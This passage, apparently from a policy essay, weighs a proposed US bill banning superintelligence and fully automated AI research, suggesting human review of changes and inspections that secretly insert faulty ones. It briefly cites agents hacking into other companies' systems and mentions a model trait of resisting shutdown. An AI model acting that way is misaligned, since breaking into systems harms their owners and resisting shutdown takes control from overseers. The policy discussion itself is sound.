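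The same wording could cover much weaker systems. AlphaEvolve, for example, automated part of improving Gemini's training code, and software that tests different training settings has automated a small part of AI research for years. Courts might decide that the bill covers only systems that automate the whole process, but a developer risking 20 years in prison would not want to rely on that. ITIF (2026), an American think tank on technology policy, objects more broadly, arguing that banning advances in AI would mean giving up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families.

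Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. He also rejects voluntary commitments as an alternative, because no other industry is allowed to set safety limits by its own tolerance for risk. The sponsors point out that OpenAI promised to halt development if its technology became too dangerous. They believe such promises have not worked, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists recent incidents as evidence, such as agents hacking into other companies' systems.

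This is a reasonable case for binding rules, but it does not answer the objection about wording. The bill could allow a hospital's scan reader and still ban every general model that writes good code. The sponsors may accept that result, since they think the leading models are already dangerous. Their summary also says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after making it safer. That could work for a trait such as resisting shutdown, but it is harder to imagine for research ability, because improving training code takes largely the same skills as other programming.

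A narrower bill could ban only loops in which no person proposes, implements, evaluates or integrates the changes. Ordinary programming help would remain legal, but so would changes that a person approves with one click. To prevent companies from evading the ban with token approvals, the law could require that the person approving a change has enough time and information to reject it, and that someone other than the agent or its developer designs the tests. Inspectors could check how often reviewers reject changes, or secretly insert faulty ones to see whether anyone notices.

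How much a law banning closed loops would slow companies depends on whether AI becomes able to do work that is hard to specify as a task. Narayanan expects people to keep doing important work of this kind, even if AI does every well-defined task. If he is right, companies will need people in the loop anyway, and the ban would slow them very little. If AI becomes able to do that work too, the required reviews could become the slowest part of research, and managers would have a strong reason to shorten them.
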